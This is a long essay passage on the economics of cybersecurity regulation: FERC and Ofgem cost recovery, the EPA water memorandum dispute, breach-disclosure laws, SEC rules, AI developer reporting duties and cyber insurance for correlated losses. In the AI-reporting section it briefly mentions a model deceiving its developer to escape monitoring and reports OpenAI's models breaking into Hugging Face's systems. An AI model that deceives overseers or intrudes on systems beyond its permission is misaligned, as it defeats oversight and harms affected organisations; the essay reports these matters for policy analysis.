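Changing a standard can take years. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard for monitoring traffic inside power companies' networks, which helps to catch intruders who have got past the outer defences. The first companies have until October 2028 to comply. The current British rules stem from an EU directive of 2016, a lawyer told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate*. The bill would let ministers change some requirements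 through secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing a new Act but gives Parliament less chance to catch mistakes.

Estonia's 2026 doctrine for defending a digital state, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, recommends a short list of controls that every regulated system must have, whatever its operator's own risk assessment concludes. New or substantially updated systems would have to meet a second list. For systems the country cannot do without, independent auditors would replace self-certification. The regulator would also limit how many internet-facing entry points each organisation may keep, and lower the limit every year on a predictable timetable.

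The doctrine's boldest proposal is modeled on aviation, where a regulator can ground an unsafe fleet. Estonia's cyber regulator would be able to suspend an unsafe system or force a switch to a tested alternative, with quick review by a court. A company may fear these measures more than a fine, which it can treat as a business expense.

But a regulator's power to shut down a system is credible only if people can manage without it. In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a security flaw. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were. Shutting down a hospital's only records system, however, could harm more patients than the weakness that prompted the order. A tested alternative therefore has to be in place first, and it may be the most expensive part of the plan. The doctrine includes no estimate of what any of this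 would cost.

Government purchasing may be a cheaper way to enforce security standards. If every central-government contract required stronger security by default, suppliers would have to develop it to win the work, and might then sell the same product to everyone. This would help a small town more than a fine would, as long as suppliers didn't charge extra for the safer version.

Many mandates leave out operators that would struggle to pay for compliance. NIS2 exempts most firms with fewer than 50 staff, and the NERC standards cover the bulk grid but not most local distribution. These exemptions spare small organisations a cost they can't afford, but leave the weakest ones no more secure. The United States tried to include small operators when it extended cybersecurity checks to drinking water systems.

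### The water dispute

On 3 March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a memorandum telling states to start checking the cybersecurity of public water systems. States already inspected these systems about every three years, in reviews called sanitary surveys. The EPA interpreted existing rules as requiring inspectors to also examine operational technology, the computers that control pumps and valves. If inspectors found a serious weakness, the utility would have to fix it.

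On 17 April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. They argued that the EPA had made a new rule without the legally required public notice, according to an article on JD Supra. Two water associations, including the American Water Works Association (AWWA), joined the case. Opponents also said that the requirements would cost suppliers too much and that customers would end up paying, MeriTalk reports.

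The court put the EPA's cybersecurity memorandum on hold on 12 July 2023, before deciding the case. The EPA withdrew the memorandum on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, gave the litigation as the reason.

The water associations called the approach ineffective and burdensome, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023), and AWWA (2023) said sanitary surveys were "not the right tool for the job". This practical objection was reasonable, because a state inspector who knows about wells and chlorine may not recognise a badly configured network, and much can change in the three years before the next visit. Still, even an inspector inexperienced in cybersecurity could ask whether a pump controller was on the open internet with its factory password.

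No equivalent federal duty has replaced the memorandum. The EPA offers tools and other help through the states, according to its *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys*. A 2018 law does require systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify every five years that they have done so. It doesn't require them to fix what they find, and many haven't even done the assessment. In May 2024 the EPA said that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements.

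AWWA prefers a body like NERC, in which the water industry would draft standards and the EPA would approve them. In 2024, members of Congress introduced a bill to create one, but it didn't pass. Such standards would probably be more practical than the memorandum but take longer to put in place.

The first full round of checks under the memorandum, on a three-year cycle, would have finished around spring 2026, shortly before the July attacks on water systems in Minnesota and six other states. Whether the checks would have stopped any of those attacks depends on how the attackers got in and whether the utilities could have afforded repairs. The EPA had offered guidance and technical help but no dedicated fund for repairs. A utility with 800 customers that needed protection costing $60,000 a year would have had to charge each customer $75 a year or find a grant.

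### How a utility passes the cost on

A large electricity company can spread the bill across many more customers, but it usually can't raise its prices without permission. Most American electricity customers buy from a monopoly whose prices a public commission controls. If such a company spends $10 million on security equipment that will last ten years, it can charge customers for the equipment only if the commission allows it. This arrangement is called cost recovery.

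1. The commission holds a prudence review. It asks whether a competent manager would have bought the equipment at that price, given what people knew at the time. If not, shareholders bear some or all of the cost.
2. If the purchase passes, the $10 million enters the rate base, the value of the investments on which the company may earn a profit. The equipment loses a tenth of its original value each year, so $1 million leaves the rate base annually.
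3. The commission sets an allowed return, here 9%, to pay the lenders and shareholders who put up the money. In the first year, 9% of $10 million is $900,000.
4. Customers pay both the $1 million loss in value and the $900,000 return. The total of $1.9 million comes to $3.80 each for 500,000 customers.

The charge then falls as the rate base shrinks:

| Year | Rate base at start | Loss in value | 9% return | Cost per customer |
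|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $1 million | $900,000 | $3.80 |
| 5 | $6 million | $1 million | $540,000 | $3.08 |
| 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $2.18 |

Over ten years, customers pay $14.95 million, or $29.90 each, before any taxes on the company's profit. Protection would otherwise cost the company more than it saves, and these payments largely solve that problem. An unregulated hospital has no comparable right to charge its patients or neighbours for backups.

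### The bias towards equipment

Salaries and subscriptions don't normally enter the rate base, so the company recovers what it spends on them but earns no return. Suppose a monitoring service would protect the network as well as the equipment does, for $1.2 million a year. Customers would pay $12 million over ten years, nearly $3 million less than they would for the equipment. The company's shareholders would still prefer the equipment if the allowed return were higher than the cost of raising the money. If investors would have accepted 7%, the extra two percentage points are worth $200,000 to shareholders in the first year and $1.1 million over ten years.

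Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a regulated company whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital will use too much capital and too little of everything else. If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, the company avoids investing.

Early tests on American power companies had mixed results. Léon Courville's *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974) found the bias, but William Boyes's *An Empirical Examination of the Averch-Johnson Effect* (1976) did not. The bias may be stronger in security than in power generation, because a commission can compare the costs of two power stations much more easily than it can judge whether a company needed another firewall or analyst.

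A commission may also review prices only every few years. If the company hires four analysts for $600,000 a year just after a review, the money comes out of profit until the next one. The bias and this delay both discourage spending on staff. Fast repair depends heavily on staff, and it becomes more valuable as AI makes attacks cheaper.

### FERC's incentive

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told FERC, which regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, to reward voluntary security spending. FERC responded with *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), known as Order No. 893. It lets a utility treat security expenses rather like equipment, recovering them over several years and earning a return on the unrecovered part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity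 Investments* (2023) notes that eligible expenses include labour, training and software subscriptions, which ordinary cost recovery discourages.

The spending must materially improve security and go beyond what is already mandatory, although a utility can also claim the incentive for complying early with a new standard. The incentive normally ends after five years, or sooner if the spending becomes mandatory.

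FERC had proposed a second incentive, an extra two percentage points of return on security investments. On the $10 million of equipment, this would have cost customers another $200,000 in the first year, or 40 cents each. It would also have made the bias towards equipment worse, since utilities don't earn a return on spending on staff. FERC dropped it and said that the treatment of expenses was enough to satisfy Congress. According to the American Public Power Association, Commissioner James Danly dissented, arguing that the final rule didn't follow Congress's instruction to encourage investment.

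Utilities have shown little interest in FERC's cybersecurity incentives. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024) concluded, 17 months after FERC issued the rule, that it hadn't achieved its main aim. The law firm's earlier *FERC Approves Rate Incentives for Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) had warned that the rule excluded utilities that sell at market prices and most non-public utilities.

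The reward may also be too small. Suppose a utility spends $1 million on training and recovers it evenly over five years. A 9% return on the unrecovered balance would total $270,000, but financing that balance at 7% would cost $210,000. Legal fees for the application could easily use up the remaining $60,000. A larger reward might attract more applicants, but customers would pay more for some work that utilities would have done anyway.

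### Paying for results in Britain

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, deals with the bias differently. It sets network companies' revenue for several years at a time and looks at total spending, without separating equipment from running costs. A fixed share of that total enters the asset base. If the share is 70%, spending £1 million adds £700,000 to the asset base whether the money goes to analysts or equipment, so the company has no financial reason to prefer one over the other.

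Under this system, companies normally keep part of any budget they don't spend, which gives them a reason to cut security work. If a company could keep half, it would gain £500,000 by quietly cancelling £1 million of that work, and it might be years before anyone noticed. Ofgem therefore ties much of the cybersecurity money to specific deliverables and can take it back if a company doesn't produce them. For work that is hard to specify in advance, it has used "use it or lose it" budgets, where companies return whatever they don't spend.

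The British approach removes the bias better than the American one does, but it pays for things that the regulator can check, such as a finished monitoring system. These are often only steps towards resilience, and they don't prove that the company could maintain supply during an attack. Ofgem also has to know enough to choose sensible deliverables. If the threat changes halfway through a five-year settlement, a company may end up completing work that is no longer the priority.

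### What customers get for their money

Consumer advocates, who argue on customers' behalf when commissions set prices, object that security spending raises bills for a benefit nobody can verify. An extra $3.80 a year is trivial for most households, but the company will also ask for money to deal with storms and wildfires and to build new power lines. Flat charges take a larger share of income from poor households. The company keeps the details of its defences confidential, so advocates may have to take its word that the equipment was necessary.

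Advocates also ask why customers should pay a bonus for something a competent utility ought to do anyway. This argument is strong against the extra two points that FERC dropped, but weaker against ordinary cost recovery. A utility that can't recover a sensible expense will probably spend less on it, and customers will suffer any blackout that results.

If a day without power costs each customer $200, a day-long blackout affecting all 500,000 costs $100 million. The equipment would then break even on its first-year charge if it cut the yearly chance of such a blackout by 1.9 percentage points. For a company with a 10% risk, that is a modest improvement. If the risk were only 2%, the equipment would have to remove nearly all of it, and the advocates would be right to oppose the purchase unless it also prevented other harm.

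Confidentiality is easier to deal with than the unknown risk. A commission can let cleared experts examine the plans in private, including one who works for the consumer advocate. It can also hire independent testers to attack the network before and after the investment to see whether the equipment made a break-in harder or recovery faster. Customers could reasonably expect to learn how long the company took to restore power in a drill, though they don't need to know which weaknesses the testers found.

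## Mandatory disclosure of risks and incidents

A government can also let companies choose their own defences and require them only to disclose their risks and security breaches. Supporters hope that disclosure will achieve the same result as minimum standards. In their account, after a company reports a breach, customers leave, investors sell, and lenders and insurers charge more, so managers improve security to avoid another one.

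Disclosure can fail at each step. A company with nobody watching its network may not notice the breach, or it may describe the breach so vaguely that readers learn nothing. Customers may ignore the news, or they may have no other supplier, as is the case for most people who drink tap water. Their reaction may cost the company less than better security would. A company that wants to improve its security may not be able to afford it.

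The hospital that turned down offline backups shows how strong the reaction to disclosure has to be. The backups cost $100,000 a year and save the hospital $40,000, so they pay for themselves only if they also prevent $60,000 a year in expected losses from publicity. With a 2% yearly chance of a crippling attack, publicity about the attack would have to cause a further $3 million in lost business and higher borrowing costs that backups would have prevented.

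### Why silence persists

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why companies might disclose their risks without a law requiring it. Suppose five utilities have yearly breach risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and a lender charges $10,000 a year for each percentage point of risk it expects. If none of them discloses its risk, the lender assumes the average, 6%. The safest utility therefore reveals its 2% and saves $40,000 a year. The remaining four now average 7%, so the 4% utility discloses too. This unravelling continues until only the riskiest utility is silent, and the lender can infer that its risk is 10%.

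The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. Suppose the lender trusts a disclosure only if it is backed by an audit that costs $25,000. The two safest utilities still pay for the audit, but the 6% utility doesn't disclose because it would save only $20,000.

The riskiest utilities also benefit when others don't know their own risk. Suppose audits are free, but five more utilities, with the same average risk, don't know how risky they are. If the 8% and 10% utilities stay silent, the lender can't tell them apart from these five and treats all seven as a 6.9% risk. Something similar happens in practice. *City Hall Has Been Hacked!* (Curti, Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) found that US state and local governments told bond buyers almost nothing about cyber risk, and noted that some governments may not know they have been breached.

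People may also fail to infer that withheld information is unfavorable. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of players who withheld information.

A law can overcome some of these obstacles, but it can't remove the risk of helping attackers. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, point out that a vague report may be a sensible security decision, because criminals can read it too. The seriousness of this objection depends on what the law requires. A list of unpatched servers would help an intruder a great deal, but a report that an attack stopped production for six days would help very little.

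### Letters to customers

US data breach laws have tested mandatory disclosure since 2003, when California began requiring organisations to tell people if their personal data had been stolen. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

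The study used identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, counted by state in six-month periods. It compared the change in states that adopted a disclosure law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't, allowing for lasting differences between states. States with more identity theft didn't pass laws sooner, which makes the comparison more convincing.

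The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the study estimated it at 5.7%, with a 95% range from 1.7% to 9.8%. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a still earlier draft, whose data ended in 2007, found an effect of 2%.

In the earlier version, Romanosky and colleagues couldn't tell which thefts came from breaches, so they measured the change in all reported identity theft. By their account, companies' breaches caused at most 35% of known cases, so those cases would have had to fall by at least 17% to reduce the total by 6%. That is a large effect for notices that many people ignored. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notice, and fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people whose data the broker ChoicePoint lost accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

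The laws could also have worked by making companies afraid of a breach, but the penalties weren't always large enough to do that. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

The effect of breach notification laws seems to depend on who receives the notice. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by Aniket Kesari, who compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states. Basic notification laws had small effects. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because regulators, unlike most customers, can investigate. Laws that also covered low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. People may stop reading notices when they get too many, although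 the increase may simply reflect frightened people reporting more thefts.

Notification laws seem to have done less for local governments, where Curti and colleagues found that they didn't reduce later breaches. But these laws also lead to more breaches being reported, which could hide a real fall in the number of breaches. Counting identity thefts, as Romanosky and colleagues did, largely avoids that problem.

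### What investors learn

Public companies also have to answer to shareholders. Researchers measure shareholders' reaction to a breach by comparing the company's share price after the news with the price they would otherwise have expected. A 2006 study by Acquisti and others found a fall of 0.6% on the day a breach became public, which didn't last. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a paper loss of $60 million.

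Even a large, lasting fall in a company's share price would not reflect most of the harm to outsiders, because investors care about what a breach will cost the company. When an attack on one hospital fills a neighbouring hospital's emergency department, the first hospital's owners lose money only if patients leave for good or a court makes the hospital pay. So disclosure to investors can help stop managers from hiding losses from shareholders, but it does little about the externality that makes companies underinvest.

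Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required public companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the incident rule in 2025, but it still applied in August 2026, when *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026) assessed its effects.

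Bell found that the rule made companies disclose breaches far more quickly. Their first reports were shorter and less specific than before, yet share prices reacted more strongly to them than to other breach disclosures, even after accounting for the severity of the incidents. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, also found that prices fell on average after these reports, and more so at smaller companies.

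These findings rest on few cases. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under the new heading by February 2025, and many of the early filers said the incident had no material effect. In May 2024, SEC staff told companies to report immaterial incidents under a different, voluntary heading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) gives a wider count, in which companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rule began, with little detail about them.

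The annual descriptions have had much less effect. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of them from 2024, measuring their length, repetition and specificity. The descriptions varied with company size, but not with whether a company had suffered cyber incidents or had serious weaknesses in its computer systems. Investors and analysts barely responded to them.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that investors may already have learned what mattered from faster reports. This could explain why prices didn't move, but not why hacked companies' descriptions resembled other companies'. The objection that mandatory disclosure produces boilerplate is therefore strong here. A better rule might require companies to report how long they took to restore their main systems in their last drill. Lawyers would find it harder to meet that requirement with a stock paragraph, and attackers would learn little from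 the figure.

### Cities and utilities that borrow

Lenders have more direct influence over cities and utilities, which sell bonds to pay for roads and pipes. Rating agencies grade how likely each borrower is to repay, and a lower grade usually means a higher interest rate. Lipton (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity is a key muni credit signal. Are issuers prepared?* that readiness for cyberattacks now affects what these borrowers pay.

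Curti and colleagues matched data breaches at US governments with bond prices. After a breach, governments paid 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points more on new bonds than similar governments did, and the gap lasted more than three years. A later summary, the Chicago Fed's *Exposure to Cyber Risk and Inadequate Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), lowered the estimate to 0.06 to 0.07 points, which amounts to nearly $60 million a year across the country.

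For a city that borrows $50 million, an extra 0.07 percentage points of interest costs $35,000 a year, or $210,000 over six years. But the city has to choose its defences before it knows whether it will be attacked. In any year, only slightly more than 0.4% of the largest fifth of governments had a recorded breach. At that rate, the expected extra interest is about $840 a year, which would hardly persuade a city to spend $60,000 on protection. Even if unrecorded breaches and AI made the true risk ten times as high, the expected extra interest would be only $8,400 a year.

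Studies disagree on whether cyberattacks always raise local governments' borrowing costs. *Cyberattacks, Media Coverage and Municipal Finance* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2023) found that counties paid more to borrow, and borrowed less, after attacks that the media covered. *Municipal Cyber Risk* (Jensen and Paine, 2023) found that towns' bond yields fell by 0.13 points after ransomware attacks, while the towns spent a larger share of their budgets on computing. Perhaps lenders expected hacked towns to take better care of their systems.

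Rating agencies rarely downgrade a borrower for a cyberattack alone. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* (2026), the agency Fitch says ratings change when an attack worsens existing problems. But Hadden and Ansell (2025), in *Growing Cybersecurity Risks in the Municipal Bond Market*, mention two recent downgrades, in California and Maryland, and say that fear of a downgrade makes borrowers reluctant to disclose attacks.

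Ratings also give well-run utilities little reason to improve. Water Finance & Management's *Cyber events could pose ‘material risk’ to water, sewer utility credit* reports that Fitch counts poor management of cyber risk against a utility but normally treats good management as neutral.

Many weak utilities don't face this pressure. The water utilities that Fitch rates are mostly large and financially strong, according to Fitch Ratings' *Fitch-Rated U.S. Water and Sewer Utilities Resilient to Cyber Risks* (2024). The American Public Power Association reports that Fitch doesn't usually rate small or medium-sized public power companies. S&P's *U.S. Public Finance Issuers' Inconsistent Cyber Security Faces State-Backed Threats* (2025) describes smaller water systems as particularly vulnerable, partly because they have little to invest.

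When the pressure does reach a poor utility, it can leave less money for defence. Fitch's analysts said in Cybersecurity Dive that the small rural utilities most exposed to attack are also the least able to raise prices to pay for protection. After a serious hack, customers may trust the managers so little that an increase becomes politically impossible. Suppose a utility needs $60,000 of protection a year and has $5 million of debt to refinance. A downgrade that adds 0.25 percentage points to its interest rate costs it $12,500 a year, about a fifth of the price of the protection. A state could instead use the same bad assessment to decide which utilities should get a grant.

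### Telling the government instead

A government agency that receives incident reports in confidence can warn other likely targets without naming the victim. This spares the victim some of the harm from publicity and provides warnings that private organisations have too little reason to share. The records could also give insurers some of the loss data they lack.

In the United States, most of these reports are still voluntary. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, required CISA to write a reporting rule for companies that run essential services. These companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA proposed a version of the rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting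 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been with the White House since 1 October. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, so the water utilities that hackers attacked in July did not have to.

Companies complained that the proposed rule was too broad and duplicated other reporting duties. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. At a small water utility, the person who would write the report may be the only one who can restore the pumps. The 2024 proposal left out water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, which spares them the work but leaves CISA knowing least about attacks on the utilities with the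 weakest defences.

CISA's new voluntary form uses a common vocabulary for describing attacks, which should make it easier to spot when several break-ins belong to one campaign. But CISA needs people to read the forms, and it is short of staff.

### Reports from AI developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now impose disclosure requirements on the largest developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a way to comply with the Act.

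| | What developers publish | Incident reports | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | A similar safety framework | To the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
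| EU code of practice | Summaries where necessary, with full reports going to the EU's AI Office | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so a similar break-in might not qualify, even though other developers and defenders could learn from such near misses.

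Customers are unlikely to punish a developer for most of these risks. A business that uses an AI model to write code loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model against a hospital. Published reports can still help the hospital directly. If the hospital learns from one that a new model can break into well-defended networks, it has a reason to practise working offline before criminals get a model with similar capabilities.

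Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public means it now describes its risks to investors as well. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement in such a filing can sue the company, which is a much bigger threat than California's fine. Anthropic's filing of 2 November put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. But the lawsuits would compensate shareholders, and the filing gives a hospital that suffers an AI-enabled attack no right to sue. A company trying to avoid these lawsuits is therefore likely to focus its filing on threats to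 its own value.

Anthropic had also published a risk report in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in November and said the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In a separate study that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

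An outside reader of the August report could not have made that estimate, which relied on internal data that Anthropic, to its credit, gave METR. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves everyone else relying on METR's summary.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions. A regulator with a legal right to see the unredacted evidence could check a developer's claims without revealing the developer's methods to competitors, if the regulator could hire people able to understand the evidence.

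## Insurance against correlated losses and the state as last insurer

An insurer has good reason to check a company's defences because it pays if they fail, whereas few customers read the company's safety report. The insurer can also reward precautions. If offline backups cut a hospital's expected loss by $40,000 a year, an insurer covering that loss can lower the annual premium by up to $40,000 and be no worse off.

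This still wouldn't persuade the hospital in the earlier example to buy backups that cost $100,000. The backups would also save patients and neighbouring hospitals an average of $160,000 a year, but an insurer gives no discount for losses it doesn't cover. If courts held the hospital liable for half of the outsiders' $8 million loss, and its policy covered those payments, the backups would save the insurer 2% × $6 million = $120,000 a year, and a discount of that full amount would more than pay for them.

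An insurer may also have a reason to limit contagion between its own customers. When neither of the two linked firms in the earlier example has protection, protecting one saves that firm $80,000 a year but cuts the pair's combined expected loss by $260,000. An insurer that covered both would gain by paying for the protection, even at $150,000. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, Pain and Romanosky (2026) review several models of this kind and note that none has yet been used commercially.

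### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers can cover house fires much more easily than cyber catastrophes or harm from AI, because house fires meet nearly all the usual conditions for insurability and the other two meet few of them.

| Condition | Cyber catastrophe | Harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar customers | Mostly met | Partly met, since uses range from chatbots to medicine |
| Losses mostly independent | Not met when customers share software or a cloud provider | Not met when customers rely on the same few models |
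| A probability that insurers can estimate | Weak, because large events are rare and attackers adapt | Weaker, because models change within months |
| A loss that someone can establish and measure | Usually met, but some victims can't confirm an attack | Often unclear whether the AI caused the harm |
| A largest loss that insurers can bear | Doubtful | Not met for the worst cases |
| Customers whose care insurers can check | Partly met | Hard to meet, because supervision of AI happens inside the firm |
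| A premium that customers will pay | Met for modest cover | Met for modest cover, where anyone sells it |

Firms are finding it harder to establish whether a cyberattack happened. Hinton (2026), in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*, reports a survey by the German digital association Bitkom. The share of firms that could confirm a successful attack fell from 87% to 67% in a year, while the share that suspected one but couldn't prove it rose from 10% to 29%. Insurers can't easily pay claims or learn from them if nobody knows whether there was an attack.

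The record of large events is more encouraging. InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks* reports that the risk-modelling firm CyberCube counted more than 100 cyber events with catastrophic potential in six years, but only seven cost insurers a noticeable share of their premiums. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CyberCube's early estimate of the insured losses was $400 million to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3% to 10% of global cyber premiums (Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine, *CrowdOut event could cause $1.5bn in losses to cyber market*, 2024). Insurers can absorb losses of that size, but a six-year record has a 94% chance of containing no 1-in-100-year disaster.

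### One flaw, ten thousand claims

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The number of claims has a standard deviation of about 10 (√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)), so in a 1-in-100 bad year the insurer pays about 123 claims, or $123 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers run the same program, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes every customer's loss at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but a year in which that happens costs $10 billion. Losses that hit many policyholders together from a shared cause are called correlated losses.

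The insurer needs enough money to pay in the bad year. Premiums provide some of it and investors provide the rest as capital, on which they expect a return. If they want 10% a year, and the insurer has no other costs, then

premiums = average loss + 10% × (bad-year loss − premiums)

The table gives the solution for both cases and for a milder third case, in which the flaw hits only a fifth of customers and ordinary independent losses make up the rest of the average loss.

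| | Independent losses | Flaw hits a fifth | Flaw hits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in the bad year | $123 million | About $2.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Capital from investors | $21 million | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |
| Premium per policy | $10,200 | $28,000 | $100,000 |

A customer with an expected loss of $10,000 might pay $10,200 to avoid the risk, but hardly anyone would pay $100,000. Cover can therefore disappear even when insurers and customers agree on the probability of a loss and act sensibly.

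Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer from correlated losses. Doubling the number of customers to 20,000 cuts losses in a bad year from 23% above average to 16% if losses are independent, but if the customers share a flaw, losses in a bad year double along with the average. Spreading the risk across countries also helps less than it does for natural disasters. Caribbean governments can pool hurricane risk because one hurricane rarely strikes all their countries, but a flaw in common software can be exploited in all of them on the same day.

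Real cyber insurance falls between these cases. CyberCube estimated that standalone cyber policies on American risks brought in $8 billion of premiums in 2023, and that insurers needed $20 billion of capital to survive a 1-in-250-year loss. That is $2.50 of capital per dollar of premium, compared with about 20 cents when losses are independent and $9 when the flaw hits everyone. The capital estimate depends on CyberCube's model of a disaster that hasn't happened, so it could be much too high or much too low.

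### What insurers cover and what they leave out

Insurers limit their exposure to correlated losses mainly by refusing to cover them. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber policies typically exclude war, terrorism and state-sponsored attacks, as well as the failure of essential infrastructure such as power and telecommunications. Insurers also set low limits on each policy's payout.

The war exclusions became stricter after NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and that Western governments blamed on Russia. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members to exclude state-backed attacks serious enough to impair a country's ability to function. The new wording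 is clearer about war, but a hospital may still not know whether its policy covers an attack until somebody works out who was behind it, which can take years.

Insurers are also beginning to exclude AI from other policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its professional and directors' policies. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with one AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. A popular model can correlate losses across its users in the same way that a shared program does.

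Some insurers are instead offering cover for AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI failures with insurers at Lloyd's, and another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began to combine insurance with audits of AI agents. An insurer that audits an agent before covering it could become a useful private regulator. But this kind of cover mostly protects the business that uses the AI, and does little for others who are harmed, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks with somebody else's model.

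Insurers can also pass correlated losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into an account and receive interest well above the normal rate. If a cyber event costs the insurer more than an agreed amount, the insurer takes some or all of the money. At the end of 2023, four insurers sold the first cyber bonds that large investors could trade, for $415 million in total. Even several times that sum would be small compared with the $20 billion in CyberCube's estimate. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. But a cyber catastrophe could also lower the value of the shares they own, so they have reason to demand higher interest on cyber bonds.

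The largest losses are still mostly uninsured. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, describes how the company Cyberwrite compared 26 known incidents with data on 69,683 insurance claims. Among large companies, only 2.5% of claims exceeded $22 million, while the costliest incident was about 140 times that amount. Cyberwrite sells risk models to insurers and looked at notorious cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about the typical attack. Small firms are better covered. Pain and Romanosky estimate that insurance pays them, on average, close to 70% of the cost of an incident.

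### The bill for the PHP emergency

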